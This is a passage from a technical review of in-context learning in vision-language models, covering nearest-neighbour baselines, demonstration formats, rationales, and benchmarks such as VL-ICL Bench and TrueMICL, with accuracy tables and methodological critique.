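Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model and the vote work the same way. On Rendered SST-2, IDEFICS and the vote scored almost the same with 16 demonstrations in the usual order. But reversing the order of the demonstrations lowered IDEFICS's score on that dataset by 15 points, and order can't affect the vote, which is a sum. IDEFICS was therefore not computing this particular vote, though it may have been doing something similar that gives later examples more weight.

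A better test compares individual answers. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three text models and conventional classifiers the same retrieved examples on six datasets and compared their answers. On news topics, with ten examples, a nearest-neighbour vote and all three models scored 88% or 89% and mostly gave the same labels. On film reviews, the vote scored 72% and the models 90% to 93%. The models and classifiers agreed more often when the examples were more relevant to the query. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models rely on pretraining when the examples are less relevant.

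However, high agreement is partly a result of high accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 88% of the time must agree on at least 76% of cases. Shared mistakes are more informative, because there are usually several possible wrong answers.

### Newer VLMs against the vote

*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 11 recent VLMs. The main test had 250 photos in ten classes, such as burns and pressure wounds. The models saw ten retrieved examples for each photo, and a vote over the same examples scored 70.8%. The table gives percentages for four of the models.

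| Model | No demonstrations | Random | Retrieved | Same answer as vote | Right when vote is right | Right when vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 72.8 | 96.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.0 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 96.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.0 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 12.8 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 36.2 | 24.7 |

The larger VLMs can beat a vote over the retrieved examples in classification, contrary to an earlier claim. They kept nearly all of the vote's correct answers and corrected about six in ten of its mistakes. Their answers still came almost entirely from the prompt. Qwen 3.5 27B chose a label from the retrieved examples 98% of the time.

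Qwen 3.5 2B had almost the same accuracy as the vote but gave a different answer for 28% of the photos. The percentages imply that both were wrong on 48 photos and gave the same wrong answer on 29 of them. If each had picked at random among the nine wrong classes, they would have matched on about five. So the small model was probably following the same misleading neighbours much of the time, although the two may also have made the same mistakes because some kinds of wound look alike.

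The larger models may have beaten the vote without learning a rule. Qwen 3.5 27B already classified 58% of the photos correctly without demonstrations, and it could have combined that knowledge with the retrieved labels, much as Tip-Adapter does. The vote was also at a disadvantage because it measured similarity with a small version of CLIP, while each VLM had its own vision encoder. A vote based on each VLM's own image vectors would show how much of the lead comes from better vision.

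*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (De Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) used made-up labels such as "Rud" and "Baz" so that prior knowledge could not help. Given three examples of each class, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 sorted photos into three classes with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

At a middle layer, the model's representations of photos from the same class lay close together in a space of about ten dimensions, out of 3,072. Removing the 15 most important dimensions lowered accuracy by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random ones lowered it by 1.9. Later layers use this space to attend to similar examples, much like the fuzzy version of an induction head.

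This supports the view that VLMs classify by comparing the query with the demonstrations. Unlike in CLIP, the similarity between two photos depends on the other images in the prompt, because those images affect where each photo lies in this space. De Senneville and colleagues argue that the early layers pick out the directions in which the prompt's images differ most. If they are right, the model adapts its measure of similarity to the task, which is closer to learning than voting with fixed similarities is.

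The result with one example per class is also unlike a simple vote. A nearest-neighbour method needs only one labelled photo of each class to beat guessing when the classes look different, but the model scored only 34.4%. With two examples per class, it scored 77.2%. Perhaps a label has to be repeated before the model uses the labels as class names.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

With long prompts, researchers can include far more examples without selecting them for each query. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples on 14 datasets, including medical, satellite and molecular images. For each dataset, the table gives the score without examples and the best score at any prompt length.

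| Dataset | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, 7 classes | 34.9 → 53.6 | 33.3 → 56.5 |
| Eye disease, 4 classes | 31.7 → 37.5 | 25.8 → 55.0 |
| Land use from satellites, 10 classes | 55.4 → 84.2 | 36.2 → 74.2 |
| Drug binding, 2 classes | 50.0 → 55.0 | 48.0 → 55.5 |

Picking the best length after seeing the results makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. This matters most for drug binding, where both models stayed close to chance. Many of the other gains are too large for this selection to explain. On the satellite images, for example, Gemini gained about 21 points for every tenfold increase in demonstrations.

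The experimenters chose the classification examples at random and, on all but one dataset, in equal numbers per class. This rules out the two simplest shortcuts, because repeating the most common label would be no better than guessing and the last demonstration was no more likely than any other to match the query. The model could still look up the most similar image in the prompt, which should also work better as the prompt grows, because the closest of 1,000 examples is usually closer than the closest of ten.

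Some of the benefit of extra examples may not depend on correct labels. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 49 extra images with no human labels. On photos of wild animals, adding unlabelled images from all the classes raised accuracy by 6.5 points. Labelling them with Gemini's own predictions raised it by another 5.5 points. The images may have helped the model adjust to the kind of photo and the range of classes.

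The two open-weight models in the study, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from demonstrations. In Martvel and colleagues' results, newer open models did benefit, at least from retrieved examples, but most of their gains came from the first eight to ten images.

Jiang and colleagues compared the VLMs with one another but not with a nearest-neighbour vote over the same images. In the wound study, Qwen 3.5 2B gained 42 points from retrieved demonstrations but still did no better than such a vote, which shows why that baseline is needed.

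## Demonstrations from another dataset and demonstrations with reasoning

Copying is less useful when the demonstrations and the query come from different datasets, but Huang and colleagues argue that a model that has learned how to do a task should still benefit from the demonstrations. They tested this in 2025, then tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning, which should give a model more to learn from.

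### Examples from a different dataset

Huang and colleagues used OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the picture. They took demonstrations either from the query's own dataset or from the other one. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset, but rose little or not at all with more from the other dataset. On OK-VQA, retrieved demonstrations gave higher accuracy than random ones if they came from OK-VQA, but lower accuracy if they came from TextVQA.

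Two newer models gave less tidy results. The table shows their accuracy in percent with 16 demonstrations.

| Model | Questions | Demonstrations | Zero-shot | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | TextVQA | TextVQA | 64.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | TextVQA | OK-VQA | 64.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | OK-VQA | OK-VQA | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | OK-VQA | TextVQA | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
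| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | TextVQA | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TextVQA | OK-VQA | 79.1 | 77.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | OK-VQA | OK-VQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | OK-VQA | TextVQA | 54.1 | 53.3 | 48.5 |

On TextVQA, IDEFICS2 gained at least as much from OK-VQA demonstrations as from TextVQA's own. Only its OK-VQA results follow OpenFlamingo's pattern.

From TextVQA demonstrations, a model could learn that the answer is written somewhere in the picture. That isn't true for most OK-VQA questions, so a model that learned this rule would do worse on them. A drop in accuracy after the switch therefore doesn't show that a model failed to learn. Huang and colleagues treat the two datasets as the same type of task, but the datasets share little more than short questions about photos.

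In most of Huang and colleagues' settings, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, and they conclude that the model barely benefits from them. But with retrieved OK-VQA demonstrations, its accuracy on OK-VQA rose from 54.1% with none to 56.4% with one and 59.1% with 32. With 32 random OK-VQA demonstrations, which show the same answer format, it scored only 55.4%. The difference of nearly 4 points must come from the content of the retrieved examples, though the model may have copied some of their answers.

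*Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* (2024) had already found that a single random demonstration often gave worse results than none when the test data differed from the model's training data. On medical images from one hospital, it reports that a well-chosen example could bring gains of up to 40.25%. But that experiment compared 50 examples on only 77 images, so some of the best example's lead was probably luck.

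### What exact matching rewards

Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenFlamingo learned little from its demonstrations except the answer format. Format matters a lot on OK-VQA because of how the dataset scores answers. Ten people answered each question, and *Rationale-guided Prompting for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) gives the score of a model's answer as

score = min(n / 3, 1)

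where n is the number of people who gave the same answer. The reference answers average only 1.3 words, according to *Knowledge Acquisition Disentanglement for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2024). One question asks what the rack on a bus is used for, and the reference answer is "bike". A model that replies "carrying bicycles" has understood the picture but probably scores zero. Huang and colleagues show a similar case, in which exact matching rejected a correct answer from OpenFlamingo because it had two words instead of one.

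Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, tested the format explanation directly by giving six VLMs demonstrations for two question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset. Under the usual scoring, many of the models improved modestly with demonstrations, but this scoring can reject correct answers because of their wording. In one dataset, for example, exact matching rejects "I don't know" when the reference answer is "unanswerable". When a language model instead judged whether answers meant the same as the reference and how good the captions were, zero-shot scores rose and almost all of the gain from demonstrations disappeared.

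A language model judge can be too lenient, as in the SMMILE study, but leniency would produce this result only if it favoured zero-shot answers. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that a judge and the standard metric ranked models on OK-VQA in the same order, but with different gaps between them. Exact matching can therefore rank models correctly but misstate the size of the differences between them.

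### Demonstrations that show their reasoning

A one-word answer gives a model little to learn from, so Huang and colleagues added a rationale, a step-by-step explanation of how to reach the answer. They compared ordinary VLMs with versions trained further as reasoning models. For example, LLaVA-CoT is a reasoning version of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. This gave four protocols:

| | Demonstrations with answers only | Demonstrations with rationales and answers |
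|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Protocol 1 | Protocol 3 |
| Reasoning model | Protocol 2 | Protocol 4 |

In Protocol 4, the model writes the rationales for its own demonstrations:

1. The experimenter gives the model the image and question from each example, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. These go into the prompt with the image and question, as a demonstration.
3. The query follows, and the model answers it in the same form.

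This keeps the demonstrations in the format that the reasoning model learned in training. Protocol 2 shows it bare answers and then expects a full explanation. The effect is clearest for LLaVA-CoT on M3CoT, a dataset of multi-step reasoning questions:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.26 | 55.26 | 51.42 | 44.26 | 42.28 |
| Rationales and answers | 56.26 | 54.62 | 53.62 | 52.29 | 50.99 |

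With eight demonstrations, the matching format raised accuracy by 8.71 points. Across three reasoning models and three datasets, it did better in 33 of 36 comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations with only answers lead the model to neglect its own reasoning. If so, the model imitates the demonstrations closely enough to lower its accuracy. But LLaVA-CoT did best with no demonstrations, so the matching format only reduced the accuracy lost by adding them.

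A model can't learn a method it doesn't already have from rationales it wrote itself. The demonstrations may also be unrelated to the query. In one M3CoT prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash gets a worked answer about which objects sink in water and another about countries with a surplus. The query is an algebra problem in which a² varies inversely with b³. Gemini solves it correctly, though neither demonstration involves inverse variation. The demonstrations could only have shown it how to work step by step and what form the final answer should take.

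### Zero-shot against the best of four prompts

Huang and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without reasoning. They compared each model's zero-shot accuracy with its best result from one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Demonstrations for ordinary models gave only answers, while those for reasoning models also included the model's own rationales. The table shows how often the best few-shot score was higher or lower than zero-shot, with the largest changes in percentage points. The 72-billion-parameter models were run only on the last three tests.

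| Dataset | Higher | Equal | Lower | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| OK-VQA | 10 | 0 | 2 | 24.0 | 2.3 |
| A-OKVQA | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| ScienceQA | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| M3CoT | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Huang and colleagues write that demonstrations didn't beat zero-shot in most cases, and conclude that current VLMs can barely learn from them. But this was true in only 35 of 66 comparisons, and most models improved on OK-VQA.

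The comparison favours demonstrations, though, because it uses the best score from four prompt lengths. If all four lengths were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average be about one standard error too high. A-OKVQA has 1,145 validation questions, so at 88% accuracy one standard error is about 1 point, and the largest gain on that dataset was half of that. The scores at different lengths aren't independent, which makes the advantage smaller, but it still works against Huang and colleagues' conclusion, so the lack of gains is more convincing than it first looks.

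These results are weaker evidence about the ability to learn, because the answers in all five datasets don't depend on demonstrations. Some models also had almost no room to improve. One InternVL2.5 model scored 98.6% on ScienceQA without demonstrations, and the InternVL2.5 training data included ScienceQA. A model trained on a dataset has already learned its format and typical answers, so a few more examples from it add little.

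The results on M3CoT, where zero-shot scores ranged from 42% to 75%, are harder to dismiss. Demonstrations sometimes lowered scores substantially. The reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 fell from 73.5% with no demonstrations to 63.4% with eight. The three Qwen2.5-VL models did slightly worse with demonstrations, but their reasoning versions did 1 to 2 points better. Gemini with reasoning rose from 71.4% to 74.7%, and beat its zero-shot score by at least 2 points at every prompt length. Since Gemini wrote the rationales itself, they may have led it to reason more carefully without teaching it anything new.

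### Whether format explains the large gains

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had by far the largest improvements. On TextVQA, one demonstration raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 74.5%, and seven more did not raise it further. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* reports 73.1% with no demonstrations, though for the version without instruction tuning and on a more lenient measure of accuracy. The model family could evidently read text in pictures without examples, so a change from wordy to short answers would explain the jump.

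On OK-VQA, Llama scored 20.1% with no demonstrations, 37.5% with one and 44.0% with eight. LLaVA-CoT, built from the same model, scored 48.9% without any. Llama's low score without demonstrations is therefore probably due to how it answered, although LLaVA-CoT's training data included A-OKVQA, a dataset of similar questions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning is a less clear case. Its accuracy on OK-VQA climbed at every step:

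| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA accuracy | 40.47 | 45.12 | 47.54 | 49.49 | 50.49 |

A model might need several examples to learn finer conventions, such as writing "bike" instead of "bicycle rack", though it shouldn't need eight to learn that answers are short. Gemini was instructed only to answer directly, not to answer in one word.

Results on A-OKVQA, where a language model judged the answers, also suggest that the gains come from format. If demonstrations made a model better at answering questions that need outside knowledge, they should help on A-OKVQA too, but Llama scored 84.0% with and without them, and Gemini rose only from 89.5% to 90.0%. The comparison is imperfect because A-OKVQA was much easier for both models. Format probably explains nearly all of Llama's gain on TextVQA and much of its gain on OK-VQA, but this explanation is still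 a guess for Gemini. Scoring the same OK-VQA replies with a language model judge would test it.

### Better rationales and closer examples

The model's own rationales might have been too poor to help. Huang and colleagues therefore removed demonstrations that the model had answered wrongly, or gave the model the dataset's rationales to rewrite in its usual format. Neither change helped consistently. For VL-Rethinker-7B, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each change alone and both together raised or lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

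ScienceQA is a poor test of removing wrong demonstrations, because a model that is right 98% of the time has almost none to remove. M3CoT is a better test. LLaVA-CoT answers only 56% of its questions correctly, so nearly half of the model's self-written demonstrations probably ended in a wrong answer. Removing them changed the model's accuracy by less than 1 point. This resembles the small effect of random labels in text models, and is the study's best evidence that a model disregards the content of its demonstrations.

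The 4-billion-weight reasoning version of InternVL2.5 was a clear exception. Removing wrong demonstrations on M3CoT raised its accuracy by 3.0 to 7.3 points, but its best score with demonstrations was 62.9%, still below the 64.5% it reached without any.

Retrieving similar demonstrations helped the ordinary Llama model on OK-VQA, ScienceQA and M3CoT, while LLaVA-CoT did better with random ones. Huang and colleagues think similar questions often share an answer but not a line of reasoning, and an ordinary model can copy the answer. Alternatively, a model may make similar mistakes on similar questions, in which case retrieval would fill the prompt with the errors the model is likely to make on the query.

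The choice of demonstrations can matter when they are selected with a better method. *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to select demonstrations and beat similarity retrieval by 4.1 points on OK-VQA. It did worse on mathematics, where a problem that looks related may need a different solution.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the dataset switch with newer models on ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, using a language model judge instead of exact matching. Demonstrations from the same dataset helped more in only some cases. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and its reasoning version both did better with demonstrations from the other dataset. As the format explanation predicts, the source of the demonstrations mattered less once answers were no longer marked wrong for their format. Most of these few-shot scores were still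 no better than zero-shot.

### Later tests

In *FewMMBench*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) found much the same in 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on nine tasks, such as counting objects and judging where things are. Instruction-tuned models gained little from four or eight demonstrations, and retrieved demonstrations did about as well as random ones. Some models without instruction tuning gained more than 10 points. This fits the finding by dos Santos and colleagues that Idefics2 relied less on demonstrations after instruction tuning, but untuned models also have more to learn about how to answer, which could also explain their larger gains.

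Adding rationales to the demonstrations lowered accuracy for every model that Dogan and colleagues tested. A Qwen2.5-VL model wrote all of the rationales, so their style may not have suited other models, but this can't fully explain the drop because the Qwen models did worse too. Written reasoning may be a distraction in tasks that depend mostly on visual perception. *OMIBench* (2026) tested harder problems, olympiad questions that require reasoning over several images, and found that demonstrations without images helped more than demonstrations with them.

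The largest models do benefit on some tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, compared zero-shot accuracy with accuracy after three retrieved demonstrations:

| Model | Questions about photos | School science and mathematics | Visual logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8 → 88.5 | 57.5 → 64.1 | 37.4 → 35.7 |
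| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.8 → 85.8 | 64.4 → 71.9 | 42.4 → 46.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 85.3 → 89.6 | 62.2 → 66.4 | 30.4 → 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 → 89.9 | 58.8 → 69.3 | 36.3 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.0 → 89.7 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 32.3 → 27.2 |

The four largest models gain 4 to 10 points in science and mathematics, more than Huang and colleagues found on any of their reasoning datasets. A demonstration with a similar problem may supply a formula or fact that the query needs. The model would then be using the demonstration's content, though not necessarily learning a new method from it.

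For the puzzles, Wang and colleagues also checked whether models found the right rule. They labelled 200 puzzles with the correct rule, and three other models voted on whether each model's written reasoning contained it. With three demonstrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right answer in 58% of cases but the right rule in 40%. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right answer in 27.5% and the right rule in 3%.

Guessing accounts for most of this gap, which Wang and colleagues see as the main weakness of in-context learning in VLMs. Each puzzle has four options, and Qwen3-VL-8B missed the rule in about 97% of cases, so guessing would give it the right answer without the rule in about 24% of cases, which matches its actual result. A more telling result is that three demonstrations hardly helped any of the models find the rule, changing the share of correct rules by less than 4 points in either direction compared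 with none.

Training can improve how a model uses demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to examine each demonstration, state a common rule and apply it to the query, with rewards for correct answers and for recognising irrelevant demonstrations. They also reduced the number of visual tokens and adjusted the model's attention to the images. Without demonstrations, the trained model solved 24.7% of the puzzles, no better than before training. With three demonstrations, it solved 38.5%, and the share of correct rules rose from 3.4% to 20.8%. The demonstrations evidently contained useful information that the original model had not used. However, the training puzzles came from the same benchmark as the test puzzles, so the model may have learned which kinds of rule to expect.

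## Visual tasks that cannot be solved without demonstrations

Researchers have built several benchmarks from demonstration-dependent visual tasks, in which the query alone doesn't determine the answer.

### Hiding the rule

Operator induction is a task with two digits and a hidden operation that stays the same throughout a prompt. This table works through one prompt with two demonstrations.

| Image | Answer shown | If adding | If subtracting | If multiplying |
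|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 2 ? 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Demonstration: 3 ? 5 | 15 | 8 | −2 | 15 |
| Query: 6 ? 3 | none | 9 | 3 | 18 |

The first demonstration fits both addition and multiplication, so 9 and 18 are equally good answers to the query. The second demonstration rules out addition, which leaves 18 as the only answer.

This ambiguity is rare. Among the 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9, 2 and 2 is the only one for which two of the three operations give the same result. If the prompt listed the three operations, one demonstration would almost always be enough to identify the right one. But the prompt doesn't list them, and 2 and 2 would also give 4 if the rule were to raise the first digit to the power of the second. More demonstrations help exclude such alternatives.

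A model can also get some answers right without demonstrations. If the three operations are equally common, a model that always adds will score about 33%, which is a fairer baseline than zero.

Another method is to hide the question. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped photos that had exactly the same question in existing datasets, then replaced the question with a general instruction. It also replaced answers that weren't numbers with nonsense words. For example, a prompt might label a photo of a red bus "dax" and a photo of a blue one "perpo". The model must work out that the words stand for colours, not the size of the bus or the weather.

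### VL-ICL Bench

Zong and colleagues created VL-ICL Bench after finding that, in ordinary question answering and captioning, demonstrations mostly taught VLMs the answer format. Four of its ten tasks require the model to produce an image, such as a picture of "perpo dogs" after demonstrations show that "perpo" means two. The other six have text answers. The table gives the percent accuracy with no demonstrations and the best accuracy at any number of demonstrations.

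| Task | What the demonstrations show | GPT-4V | LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Open MiniImageNet | which made-up name belongs to which of two kinds of object | 0 → 78.0 | 0 → 98.7 |
| CLEVR Count Induction | that the answer is the number of objects with a given attribute | 6.0 → 42.0 | 0.5 → 42.3 |
| Operator Induction | which operation links two digits | 24.0 → 92.0 | 33.3 → 75.6 |
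| Interleaved Operator Induction | the same, with each digit in its own image | 36.0 → 74.0 | 38.3 → 47.8 |
| TextOCR | that the answer is the text inside a red rectangle | 39.3 → 50.0 | 48.5 → 51.7 |
| Matching MiniImageNet | that the label depends on whether two photos show the same kind of object | 0 → 58.2 | 0 → 70.3 |

The operator induction result is the most informative because learning the answer format alone could not have raised GPT-4V's accuracy to 92%. A model that formatted every answer correctly but always applied the same operation would still be wrong about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4V must have used the demonstrations to choose the operation, although it had already learned all three operations in pretraining.

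Scores on the two MiniImageNet tasks are easier to misread. Models score zero without demonstrations because they can't guess a made-up word. Once the prompt has shown the two possible words, picking one at random is right half the time, so a model can gain the first 50 points just by learning what the possible answers are. On the matching task, five models peaked between 49.9% and 51.1%, and GPT-4V did only slightly better.

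Zong and colleagues also report "efficiency", the area between a model's zero-shot score and its accuracy curve as demonstrations are added. This measure counts the first 50 points of accuracy as in-context learning. As a result, the small model VILA-7B has a higher efficiency on the matching task (44.6) than GPT-4V (38.3), although VILA-7B's best accuracy is no better than guessing.

Many models improved with the first few demonstrations and then got worse. Zong and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of images and tokens. But when they extended the context windows of two models from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, performance often stayed much the same, so a short context window can't be the only problem. Model size seems to matter too. Of the LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion weights in the language model, only the largest improved with demonstrations on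 every task.

### TrueMICL

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a second benchmark, TrueMICL, in *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*. Several of them had earlier found that removing demonstration images made little difference to question answering. They wanted tasks that could not be solved without those images and that linked images to answers in ways uncommon in training data. The images also had to be easy to perceive and the reasoning within the language model's abilities, so that a failure would point to a problem with in-context learning. Finally, researchers should be able to generate more examples and adjust the difficulty.

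TrueMICL has seven tasks. Each has 30 examples to draw demonstrations from and 100 test queries, except Character Classification, which has 50. The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion weights. The two kinds of prompt that include demonstrations each contain four demonstrations, chosen at random.

| Task | What the model must produce | No demonstrations | Demonstrations without images | Full demonstrations |
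|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator Induction | the result of a hidden operation on two digits | 13.7 | 18.7 | 67.3 |
| Clock Math | the result of a hidden operation on the numbers the clock hands point to | 24.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Outlier Detection | the odd colour or the odd shape | 41.3 | 46.3 | 86.7 |
| CLEVR Count | the number of objects of a certain kind | 34.3 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Sudoku | the missing digits in a grid | 88.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
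| Palindrome Number | the missing part of a palindromic sequence | 30.3 | 38.3 | 96.0 |
| Character Classification | the new name given to a film character | 23.0 | 24.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |

The two kinds of demonstration have the same text, so the difference in results comes from the images. Adding the images raised Qwen2-VL's average by almost 37 points. On the ordinary questions of VQAv2, the same three conditions gave 78.6%, 78.7% and 79.1%. Qwen2-VL evidently uses demonstration images when a task requires them but gains almost nothing from them otherwise.

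This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' main claim that current VLMs neglect demonstration images and mostly imitate the text. Removing images also breaks the prompt's usual pattern, but that is unlikely to fully explain the result, because Shabtay and colleagues found a 30-point loss on five of these tasks when they only shuffled the images.

The description fits Idefics3 better. Its average accuracy in the three conditions was 26.0%, 29.1% and 42.0%, and most of the gain from images came from Sudoku and Character Classification. Images raised its accuracy on operator induction only from 10.3% to 16.0%, and on palindromes from 28.7% to 29.3%. On Character Classification, its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 67.7%. A model can succeed at that task by finding the most similar face and repeating its name, which Idefics3 could apparently do without being able to infer an arithmetic rule.

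Sudoku violates Chen and colleagues' first principle, because Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the puzzles without any demonstrations, presumably because the rules are widely available online. Without sudoku, the model's averages would be 27.8%, 32.8% and 75.1%, and the effect of the images would be even larger. A harder version of the task is a better test, at least for GPT-4o, which solved none of those puzzles without demonstrations and 91% with four.

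Demonstrations without images can also reveal the rule in operator induction. With digits from 1 to 9, no sum or difference exceeds 18, but 41 of the 81 possible products do. An answer of 42 therefore shows that the operation is multiplication, even without the image. With four random multiplication demonstrations, at least one answer would exceed 18 about 94% of the time. Qwen2-VL gained only 5 points from text-only demonstrations, so it probably made little use of this clue, but a stronger model might use it more.

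Without demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 8% on operator induction and 2% on Clock Math. With four full demonstrations, it scored 100% and 87% on those tasks, and 96% or more on every other task tested except the harder sudoku. Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to 20 people, who generally failed without demonstrations and did better with them.

### DARA and the limits of training on the task

Chen and colleagues blame the neglect of images on how models divide their attention between images and text. Their remedy, Dynamic Attention Reallocation (DARA), learns a scaling factor for each image. In an attention head, a matrix S contains a score for every pair of tokens, and column j holds the scores for attending to token j. DARA multiplies the columns by the factors on the diagonal of a matrix F:

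S′ = SF and O = softmax(S′)V

V contains the information the head can pass on, and O is the head's output. Text tokens keep a factor of 1. Within each head, all the tokens of one image share a factor that starts at 1, and training changes only these image factors. With four demonstration images, a query image and 32 heads in the first layer, DARA trains only 5 × 32 = 160 numbers.

The softmax function makes each token's share of attention proportional to e raised to its score. One learned factor, 1.27, turns a score of 2 into 2.54, which multiplies that token's weight relative to the text by e^0.54, or about 1.7, but it also turns a score of −2 into −2.54, which divides the weight by about 1.7. Factors above 1 therefore increase the weight only of tokens with positive scores, although Chen and colleagues describe them as amplifying attention to images. In the case they measured, the total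 share of attention on images did rise, from 28% to 46.7%.

DARA raised the average score on TrueMICL from 77.7% to 83.0% for Qwen2-VL, from 42.0% to 48.7% for Idefics3 and from 44.6% to 52.8% for Phi-3.5-Vision. The gains were 13 to 25 points on Character Classification and averaged 4 to 5 points on the other six tasks.

However, Chen and colleagues trained the factors for each task on the same 30 examples they drew the demonstrations from. This training adjusted the model to the task before it received the prompt, so its higher score is not a result of in-context learning alone. In operator induction, the model still had to use the demonstrations, because the operation varies between prompts and the 160 factors can't specify which one applies. But training could have prepared it for the kind of image and the kind of rule.

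A better test is to train the factors on one task and use them on another. This usually helped Qwen2-VL, by up to 4.67 points. But many of the gains were only 1 to 3 points on 100 test queries, so the evidence that DARA trains the model to use demonstration images across tasks is modest.

Training more weights had a much larger effect. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Idefics3 with LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. This trained millions of weights and raised its accuracy on operator induction from 16.0% to 67.7%. Thirty examples are probably too few to teach a model to read digits or do arithmetic, so Idefics3 must have had these skills already and failed to combine them with the demonstrations.

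DARA's benefits have been less consistent in newer models. Shabtay and colleagues found that it left Qwen3-VL-8B's average over 11 tasks unchanged at 62.3%.

### Scores of newer models

Shabtay and colleagues also tested larger models on five TrueMICL tasks, leaving out Sudoku because every model solved it perfectly. They averaged scores over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations, so a perfect score may be impossible when one demonstration isn't enough to determine the answer. The table shows scores for three of the tasks and the average for all five, in percent.

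| Model | Operator Induction | Clock Math | Palindrome Number | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.6 | 36.1 | 95.1 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 43.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.3 | 31.0 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 63.9 | 59.0 |

These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 87% on Clock Math, because GPT-4o always had four demonstrations and a more specific question. The wording makes a large difference. On two TrueMICL tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.3% with an instruction written for the task and 44.8% with a general instruction just to look at the demonstrations. One of the task-specific instructions includes the phrase "the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number", which leaves only the operation to infer. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that the model relies on hints in the text instead of learning from the images.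 But the general instruction leaves more to infer, so a model that used the images well could still score lower with it.

Newer models have almost solved the made-up names task from VL-ICL Bench. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a version with five kinds of object. GPT-4.1 scored 96.5% with one example of each kind and 100% with two. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B rose from 19.5%, about chance, to 98.5% with four examples of each. A model can solve the task by repeating the name given to the most similar photo, so it is no longer a good test of whether models learn rules.

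Other hidden rules are still difficult. *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on rows of simple shapes, with no instruction. In one group of tasks, the models had to apply a hidden change to the row, such as reversing it or swapping two neighbours. With 16 demonstrations, the best model got 21.8% of these right. The tasks were also hard, though less so, when the shapes were written as words.

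### Training models to learn from demonstrations

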